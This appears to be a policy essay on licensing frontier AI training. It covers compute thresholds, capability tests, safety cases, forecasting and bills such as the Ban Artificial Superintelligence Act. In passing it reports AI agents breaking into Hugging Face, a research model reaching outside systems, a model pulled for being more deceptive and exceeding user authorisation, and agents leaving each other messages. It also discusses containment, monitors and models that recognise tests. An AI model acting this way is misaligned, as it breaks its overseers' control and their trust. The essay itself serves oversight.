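If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If it falls sixfold each year, slightly faster than the fast end of Epoch's range, the same capability takes about 2.8 × 10^24. In the slower case, a model with that capability is far below the three higher thresholds and just above the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the faster case, it is below all four unless someone lowers a threshold.

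As developers buy more chips, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. By June 2025, Epoch had counted over 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. Many of those figures are Epoch's estimates, since companies seldom publish them. A board that reviewed every model above that threshold would have had dozens to review, some of them well behind the frontier.

These trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. An authority that wants a manageable number of cases should raise it, whereas one that wants to keep catching the same dangerous capability should lower it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce must set the threshold where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, and must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances would usually be a reason to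 lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it, and the review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

The argument for a one-way power is that it stops an agency from extending its own reach to small companies and universities, while Congress can always pass a lower number. But Congress is slow, and by the arithmetic above, matching the capability of a 10^26-operation model will take only 10^25 operations after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 at the faster one.

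The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is better in this respect, because its secretary would revisit the threshold each year. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill falls in between, because its Energy Secretary could write a new definition but would need Congress's approval. The secretary would at least have test results to offer as evidence, since the bill's text on Congress.wiki also requires a detailed recommendation to Congress on federal oversight within 360 days, drawing on the results of the testing programme. S. 5616 would have required the Commerce Secretary to send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, based on how models could increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

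Adjusting a compute threshold does not help when more compute no longer means more capability. Epoch found in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a generally weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more compute again, so the case is not evidence that scale had stopped mattering.

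Developers can also improve a model without training it further, by giving it more time to reason about each answer or better software tools. None of the four bills counts computation spent on using a finished model toward its training total.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

An alternative to a compute threshold is to regulate what a model can do. Sanders and Casar use both, combining a compute threshold with a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Their early summary included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The introduced bill, as Stan describes it, covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equalled people at many tasks and beat them at a few would have met the earlier definition but probably not the later one.

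Under either version, somebody has to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare with. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that experts think a technical definition is difficult because the boundaries between levels of AI are blurred. It also quotes Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, who argued that the bill would in practice ban AI because some executives could say they had already passed its threshold. If he meant the compute line, he was right that models had passed it, as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and the pause on deployment applies to unreleased systems.

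The bill also defines superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to TRT Haber, the campaign group ControlAI welcomed defining it by a capacity to overpower the federal government, because lawmakers would then not need to predict how such a system would work. That is an advantage over a threshold based on the number of computing operations, but the capacity would be hard to prove. No developer can safely run the decisive test, so an official would have to infer the capacity from smaller tests, and a company facing a permanent ban would dispute that inference.

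The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are narrower abilities that are easier to test. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. An adviser who worked on the bill told reporters that the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

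Even these need careful drafting, because "deceive humans", read literally, could cover a chatbot that plays a bluffing game. The FRONTIER Act defines deception more precisely. The model must have deceived its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. However, the Act uses this definition for incident reports, not to decide which models it covers.

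The FRONTIER Act is also more precise about weapons. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", so a tester can use what a person could have done with a search engine and a library as a baseline. Establishing that baseline still takes expensive experiments, and it changes as more information becomes public.

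However it is worded, a capability test cannot by itself decide which pre-training runs need permission, because no one can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists. Until then, the developer can only forecast them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, but it also found that certain abilities, the ones a reviewer would most want to know about, remained hard to predict.

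### Counting the developer's money

A company's size is an attractive trigger because its accounts exist before the training run starts. Of the four bills, only the FRONTIER Act sets revenue and spending tests. The tests use totals for the previous 36 months, include affiliated companies, and are applied on the first day of each month.

| Category | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
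| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and must meet both financial tests. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Independent verification organisations, which are licensed private assessors, would examine only the very large developers.

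Requiring revenue as well as spending protects start-ups, but it also exempts some laboratories that ought to worry a regulator, because a model's ability to help with a weapon does not depend on its sales. A company that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and had no revenue would not be "large" under the bill. If it then earned $4 billion in three years, it would be "large" but not "very large", and the licensed assessors would still have no duty to examine it.

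The bill also gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large to publish its framework, or longer if the law is less than nine months old when the company qualifies. A newcomer could therefore finish a short training run before its first obligation took effect. Dropping the revenue test would close the larger gap and still exempt any group that cannot raise $1 billion.

### Compute as a first filter

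Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections, but reply that a threshold need only be used to choose which developers get a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute suits this purpose because developers know how much they will use before they start, it is easy to calculate, it rises with cost and so spares small projects, and it is roughly related to capability. They did not think it should determine which precautions a developer must take. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, replied that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for thresholds to work well.

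The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on what a developer must do after crossing the line. A threshold that catches 20 harmless runs for each dangerous one is tolerable if developers only have to submit a short filing, so the authority can set it low. The same threshold would be very burdensome if they had to wait months for permission. A sensible sequence would require a short filing at a low compute line, test checkpoints during training, and apply heavier duties to models that show a listed capability. Roll Call describes something similar in the Sanders and Casar bill, under which companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public deployment. However, that bill attaches an immediate pause to its 10^25 line, which is a heavy consequence for such an imprecise threshold.

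A first filter also has to catch dangerous models, because any it misses get no further review. Specialised biology models are the clearest gap. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the common American threshold of 10^26. S. 5616 mentioned models designed for biology but still required them to exceed 10^26, and the FRONTIER Act covers only general models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three later bills has a lower compute threshold for biology.

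## What a developer would submit and how it would be judged

A developer whose planned run crossed the legal threshold would have to submit a filing, and a reviewer would decide whether it was adequate. The academic designs describe the order of these steps in detail but give much less detail on what a developer must prove to pass.

### Two licences with different conditions

An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), suggested that governments might require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. Its 24 authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although according to a note in the paper, none of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

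To get and keep the release licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards. The standards would require it to test the model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it, let outside experts examine the model, and choose safeguards that match the risk. The developer would repeat the assessment if important new information appeared after release. The assessment could lead to anything from unrestricted release to no release.

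The development licence would require less. The developer would need enough security to protect the model from theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. As described, the last requirement is only to carry out the assessment. It sets no level of risk at which the developer would have to abandon the run.

The licence could cover either the company or the activity. A company licence suits security and record-keeping, which change little from one training run to the next, but a reviewer judging a particular model needs to see each run. Anderljung and colleagues cite as precedents the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and the special certificates that American experimental aircraft need before test flights.

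They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They also warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods and burden safety research. The Hugging Face break-in supports their concern about harm before release. It is more debatable whether the break-in also shows a potential for large-scale harm, since the agents took a limited amount of data and nobody was hurt.

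### One run through *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* describes a five-phase procedure run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the Energy Department. Suppose a company plans a model with 600 billion parameters, all used for every token, and 40 trillion tokens of training text. Pre-training would take about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the company expects reinforcement learning to add 3 × 10^25.

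The company first reports the planned total of 1.7 × 10^26 to the agency. The threshold is 10^26, so the run needs certification. A run of 5 × 10^25 would normally need no permission, but the agency could require it for an unusual design.

The agency then appoints a board of independent machine learning experts and its own senior inspectors and officials. This board makes the decision at each later gate. The company sends it an application with five parts:

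- the model's design, its training data and where the company plans to deploy it
- a timeline with the number of operations for each stage of training
- forecasts of the model's test scores at various checkpoints, each with a tolerance range
- safety measures for the training period, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
- the security of the data centres, staff credentials and code

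The company might forecast, for example, that the model will solve 20 to 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks halfway through training. The board would check the reasoning behind that forecast and inspect the data centre. If it could not verify the forecast, it would probably refuse permission.

The forecast also determines how much protection the run needs. A company that guesses too high pays for unnecessary security, and one that guesses too low risks a pause later, so companies have a reason to forecast accurately. However, a company could set its tolerance ranges so wide that no result would fall outside them. The design allows wide ranges for very novel models, and the board would have to watch for abuse.

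Now suppose the halfway checkpoint solves 45% of the tasks. The company must revise its forecasts and, if the new ones are much higher, strengthen its security. It may continue if the board finds the new forecasts convincing or accepts that the extra ability is not a concern. The board can order a pause if it would have refused the original application based on the new figures. It can also order one in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

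While the model trains, the agency and the company agree on how to test it. The agency leads the drafting of a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment for each. Training takes months, so planning the tests during that time should shorten the wait after training.

After training, the company runs the experiments, trying to draw out the model's worst behaviour with any technique future users might have. Inspectors have full access to the weights. They watch some of the tests and repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which.

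If the model fails one requirement, say by helping with attacks on power stations, the board can ask for more evidence. The company can retrain the model or narrow its planned use, perhaps to a few vetted security firms. Retraining means repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, so many companies would choose the narrower use. Once the model meets every requirement, the company receives a certificate that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. Testing, incident reports and inspections continue after release.

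The procedure is thorough, but *Certified Safe* does not say what the requirements should be, noting that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the report itself. It also warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions could rely more on general principles. Applying general principles would require more judgement from the board in its first years, when it had little experience.

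### A gradual path to permission

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes introducing the same powers gradually. At first, the company with the 600-billion-parameter model would only have to notify the government before training. Later it would submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, covering the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security and the planned tests. Independent assessors would comment on this submission.

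The last step would be preapproval. Developers would need regulators' permission for particular training runs, as is already the case for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If regulators were not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. Belfield also suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models.

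The government would move from one step to the next as models became more capable and dangerous. This would leave the timing to politicians, who might never take the last step. But by the time anyone could refuse a training run, reviewers would have years of filings to compare with what had happened.

Belfield expects the burden to be small, partly because each company would do a frontier run only once or twice a year. That assumption now looks outdated. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In tests, the newer model was more deceptive and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs. If each of those runs needed preapproval, a single base model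 could require several applications a year.

### A safety case for a run that has not started

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as arguments about deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build.

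*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even without those controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Before pre-training, the developer has to rely mostly on forecasts of what the model will be unable to do and on controls the developer can test in advance.

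For the imaginary run, the main claim might be that the company can train this model in this data centre, without live internet access, at an acceptable risk. It would need support from narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence available before the run |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Attempts by the company's strongest existing models to break out |
| If it tries, someone or something will stop the run in time | Drills, with a measured time from alert to shutdown |
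| Nobody can steal the weights | Inspections and simulated break-ins |
| Training will not reward cheating | Checks of the tasks and of the programs that grade them |
| The model's abilities will stay within what these protections can handle | Forecasts from smaller runs |

The last claim is the weakest, and the first depends on it. A sandbox that contains today's best model may not contain its successor, which the company is training because it expects a more capable model.

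OpenAI has published the most detailed guidelines for such a file. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover three kinds of protection:

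- **Alignment training**, to discourage unwanted behaviour. The developer would fix tasks that the model can pass by cheating, and track how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Above a set rate, the run could not proceed.
- **Containment.** The developer would use checkpoints from the run itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. Records of what agents did would go into storage that nobody can alter.
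- **Monitoring.** If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors. It also notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

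The company's internal procedure is unusually strict. A member of another team writes a dissent report identifying flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case, and the company would need a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermined it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds a useful requirement, that the company should be able to trace where it has used a misbehaving model, for instance to write or grade training data for other models.

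A public board could adopt the dissent report almost unchanged. The vetoes are less reassuring because every veto holder works for the company that wants the model.

By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as IT之家 reported. An inspector could test that claim in an afternoon. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to give the order, which was the larger problem in September.

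These guidelines can't be applied unchanged to the start of pre-training, because testers can examine a model before reinforcement learning but not before pre-training. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A board could ask for similar smaller-scale training and tests before a large run, and the results would be better evidence than a written plan.

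Outside researchers have started to examine claims of this kind. Apollo Research, one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of the employee level that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

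### How good the forecasts are

Developers can forecast a model's average error at predicting text quite well. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to hundreds of smaller training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The formula gives a loss of about 1.79 for 600 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, and about 1.81 with half as many tokens.

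A board would learn little from this. The second half of pre-training takes about 7 × 10^25 operations and reduces the loss by less than 1%, and neither number measures the model's ability to break into a server. The formula's constants are also uncertain. When Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 to data recovered from the paper's charts, its version predicted a loss of about 1.88 for the same model. A developer would get a better prediction by fitting a formula to its own recent runs.

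Forecasting a model's abilities takes a second step, which is predicting test scores from loss. *Certified Safe* cites a method for this but notes that it may not detect abilities that emerge suddenly in larger models. New techniques can also make a forecast out of date, as step-by-step prompting did when it improved every sufficiently capable model at once.

OpenAI nevertheless wants to use a measure of this kind in common safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that developers should show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For the imaginary run, perplexity would fall from about 6.1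 halfway through pre-training to 6.0 at the end.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity could help a board notice an unexpectedly strong model, but the board would need other tests to decide whether the model was dangerous.

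A model's conduct is harder still to forecast. No formula would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would start leaving each other messages.

### What medicines, aircraft and reactors offer

All three industries have a stage of review before the dangerous work begins and another before general use.

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the risky stage | Laboratory and animal results, with a plan for human trials | A certificate that restricts how a prototype may fly | A preliminary safety report, before construction |
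| Before general use | Trial results, often from thousands of patients | Proof that the design meets each agreed requirement | A final safety report, before operation |
| Main evidence | Statistical comparison of groups of patients | Tests against detailed published standards | Engineering analysis of how accidents could start and what would stop them |
| What AI lacks | Trials that reproduce determined attackers and rare failures | The published standards | Enough understanding of how a model works inside |

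The drug model suits AI in one respect, because regulators can approve a medicine without fully understanding how it works if the trials are good enough. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study for the AI Now Institute, attributes the Food and Drug Administration's power to its control over entry to the market. This control gives the agency "a big stick", in the study's words, as quoted in *Certified Safe*. A release licence would give an AI regulator similar power, but not over models that a developer kept for internal use.

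*Certified Safe* prefers aviation as a model, because there too a company designs a product, builds a prototype at great expense and then tests it. Aviation rules are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at every point in take-off from 400 feet above the runway. Regulators add special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Special conditions would be a good way for an AI board to deal with new abilities, once it had a basic set of rules to add to.

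In support of this model, *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. A collision over Washington has since killed 67 people, in January 2025. The figure also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346. Those crashes are more relevant to AI, because the regulator had certified the aircraft after Boeing employees misled it about the flight-control software involved. An AI board would depend even more on what developers told it, at least until it had its own experts and computers.

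Nuclear regulation is the closest precedent for a development licence. In the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it, and it updates its safety analysis in between. Belfield cites nuclear safety cases as a model for training runs. But a nuclear engineer can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave when it cannot complete a task.

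### The missing standard of proof

Critics can object that a licensing board would have no accepted way to tell a good application from a bad one. Supporters partly agree. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without an agreed standard, a board could refuse every application or approve whatever a well-funded company submitted, depending on how strict it was.

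If testers run 30,000 trials and the model never tries to escape, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But if the training run involves 10 million attempts at tasks, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 escape attempts. The limit also holds only if the trials resemble the real run and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, a concern that doesn't arise in testing aircraft.

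The usual reply is that requiring developers to file evidence would create the standard over time. Drug regulation gives this some support. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their products worked, but the FDA did not define that phrase in detail until 1970. Aviation regulators also publish guidance on how to meet common requirements, so later applicants can learn from earlier ones. *Certified Safe* argues that approval rules give developers a reason to invent better tests, which would get their models approved sooner.

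However, medical researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade before the 1962 law, and knew how to interpret them. AI testers have no equally trusted method for detecting rare failures in a model that may recognise that it is being tested. Requiring developers to file would produce more evidence and make applications easier to compare, but it would not guarantee that anyone finds such a method.

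If governments wait, the companies may set the standard themselves. OpenAI has argued that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Their engineers know the most about these systems, but they would be writing standards that their own employers had to meet.

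The objection is strongest against a board that would refuse runs because of what a future model might be able to do, and much weaker against one that checks whether a sandbox is closed to the internet, an alert reaches someone and a run stops when ordered. A new board could make those checks binding from the start. It could also collect capability forecasts, but not refuse runs based on them until it had seen how often they were right.

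## Proposals for a body that could forbid training

The strongest kind of review makes it unlawful to train a frontier model without permission. In the spring of 2023, the head of a leading AI company and the head of a think tank that advises the Pentagon proposed this in testimony to the US Senate. Several groups have since worked out how a body with this power might operate, and in September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put a version of the idea into a bill.

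### The 2023 hearings

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, told an Armed Services subcommittee in April 2023 that the country needed a "licensing regime" for AI. He wanted it to cover the models and the computation behind them, with security guarantees before anyone deployed the most capable models. He was especially worried about companies publishing weights that competitors abroad could then use. His argument is mainly for preventing theft and controlling release, which a government could do without deciding whether a training run should happen.

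In his written testimony for a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set tests for models to pass before deployment and require independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

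Altman's answer left unclear how the agency would judge an application to train, because tests before deployment would not help with that decision.

His view of licensing has also changed. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. By September 2026 he and other executives were calling for more government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Oversight can be much weaker than a licence requirement, so his 2023 testimony remains poor evidence that he would support licensing now.

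### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chairman and senior Republican of the subcommittee that heard Altman, published their framework that September. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

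To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general share in enforcement.

The framework treats registration and licensing as almost the same thing, although a regulator can refuse only a licence. It places the duty on companies "developing" models, which suggests they would need the licence before training. But the only test it requires comes before deployment, and the other conditions concern how the company is run. A company with all four programmes could presumably train whatever it liked. The framework also has no standard for refusing or suspending a licence and no appeal process, which is unsurprising in a short statement of principles.

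The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) interpreted the framework as requiring a licence to develop models, and proposed some of the missing detail. The licensing body would examine the developer's safeguards and information security, and the model's skill at tasks such as writing malware, designing biological weapons, copying itself and strategically deceiving people. A fast-track form would keep the caseload down by exempting models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for detecting fraud or forecasting demand.

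Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework "a strong and positive step". The two senators' next bill on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would not require a licence for development, so a developer could train a system before any federal testing. As Congress Docket summarises it, nobody could deploy an advanced system commercially unless its developer took part in that testing and handed over code, training data and weights on request.

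### Permits and ceilings

The State Department commissioned Gladstone AI's action plan, *Defense in Depth* (2024), but did not endorse it. The plan proposes interim safeguards, after which Congress would create an agency with the power to write rules and issue licences. Above one compute threshold, a company would need the agency's permission to train a model and again to deploy it. Above a higher threshold, training would be illegal. The plan also recommends that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

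The higher threshold is a ceiling above which the agency would refuse every run, so it would not have to judge a company's forecast about a model that does not yet exist. But the agency would still need evidence to decide when to raise the ceiling. Developers could not gather that evidence by training larger models, so it would have to come from smaller runs, better safeguards or a better understanding of how models work.

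The Center for AI Policy turned its suggestions into a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. Developers of systems in the upper tiers would need permits from a new federal agency, while developers of narrow tools could use a fast-track form. The bill would also let officials halt work and take control of equipment in an emergency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read.

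A permit agency needs some power to suspend work, because a run can become dangerous after the agency has approved it. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face over about four days, less time than most agencies need to hold a hearing. Taking over a company's computers is harder to justify when an order to stop would be enough, so a sensible law would allow it only if the company ignored the order or could not carry it out.

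ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) is the most restrictive of the three. It would prohibit developing superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and "unbounded" systems, whose developers cannot show in advance what the systems will be unable to do. National regulators would enforce the prohibitions by licensing large training runs, the data centres that carry them out, and significant new applications. An international treaty would commit other countries to the same limits.

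The rule about unbounded systems determines how much a regulator could permit under this plan. No developer can yet reliably show, before training a frontier model, what the model will be unable to do. A strict regulator would therefore refuse almost every frontier run, and the licence would work much like a moratorium. ControlAI would probably accept that result, since the plan's first aim is to prevent superintelligence from being built. A less demanding test would better suit anyone who wants frontier training to continue under supervision.

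In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research model showed that it could reach outside systems. Under a plain reading of the rule about breaking out, the company could not have continued to use it. A regulator would have to decide whether the model had this ability in general or only in a badly built sandbox.

A company that failed to get a permit from a U.S. federal agency could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how such agencies make decisions. The judge would ask whether the agency had followed the law and given adequate reasons, and would usually send a faulty decision back to the agency instead of granting the permit. Unless a court intervened early, the training run would remain unlawful during the case. A quick review by different experts inside the agency might help a developer more than the right to sue.

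### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Senate version on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and has different rules for different stages:

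| When | What would be unlawful | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence | Only a new law |
| During the pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system, or deploying an unreleased one | The end of the pause, once the department is fully staffed and has set its safety rules |
| After the pause | Building or selling advanced AI without authorisation, or deploying a system without approval | A charter for the company and approval for the system |

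The department could not grant exceptions to the permanent ban on building superintelligence, however good the safety case, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. The early summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Under that wording, a developer would have to test what its model could do after further training or with better tools, not just how it behaved when training ended.

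Press accounts differ on what would need permission after the pause. The Los Angeles Times mentions federal approval only before deployment. Roll Call adds that companies would submit plans before development. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Tom's Guide describes both an authorisation to develop or distribute and a later approval to deploy.

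These accounts are compatible if the bill requires two kinds of permission. The charter would license the company, and the later approval would allow it to release a particular system. Both training and release would therefore require permission, because a company without a charter could not lawfully build an advanced model.

It is less clear whether a company with a charter would need a separate permit for each run. According to Roll Call, companies submit the plans but get "final approval" only for deployment. The department would write the detailed rules, so it might let a company start training as soon as it had filed a plan, in which case a careless plan would go ahead unless officials intervened. It might instead make the company wait for an answer, which would stop a careless plan before training began.

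Withdrawing a charter, which the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", is a very large penalty for a single bad training run. A regulator might hesitate to impose it on a company if hospitals, banks and other government departments used its models every day. For ordinary faults, the department would need a smaller power, such as ordering one run to stop.

The bill would let the body inspect an existing model before release and order the developer to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The body would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to resist shutdown commands and carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

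Disconnecting a model is practical when the developer runs it on its own computers. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of copies may exist on computers that the department cannot find. Removing a capability is also uncertain. Developers can train a model to refuse a task, but further fine-tuning often restores the behaviour. A model that can no longer find software flaws would also be less useful to the people who repair them.

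### What would stop during the pause

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the most detailed account of the pause. During the pause, companies could continue to offer models they had already released, but could not fine-tune or further train them.

Without a ban on fine-tuning, a company could stop pre-training and still make its existing models much more capable through reinforcement learning. But developers also use fine-tuning to correct dangerous behaviour. If customers found a reliable way to get weapons advice from a released model, a developer subject to the ban could add a filter outside the model but could not train the model to refuse. Supervised removal of dangerous capabilities would need an exemption from the pause for the same reason.

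The pause could also affect people outside the large companies. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the bill's 10^25 threshold, so a university group that fine-tuned it for a safety experiment would be modifying a covered system. The law could therefore forbid some of the safety research that supporters hope a pause would make time for. An exemption for small modifications made under agreed conditions would solve most of this problem, as long as it excluded long runs of reinforcement learning.

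In a press release republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous abilities, such as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". That ban would not depend on when the department opened, but the government would need to borrow staff from existing agencies to enforce it until the department had inspectors.

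### Who would want the pause to last

The pause has no fixed end date, so anyone who could delay the new department or its rules could also prolong the pause.

Such delays happen even when nobody intends them. The 2025 suspension of funding for dangerous biology research, for example, lasted more than a year past the deadline for its replacement. Creating a cabinet department would be harder. Congress would have to fund it, and the president would have to nominate a secretary for the Senate to confirm. The department would then have to recruit experts whom AI companies also want, and write rules in a new field. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the 16 federal rules it studied took about four years on average to complete.

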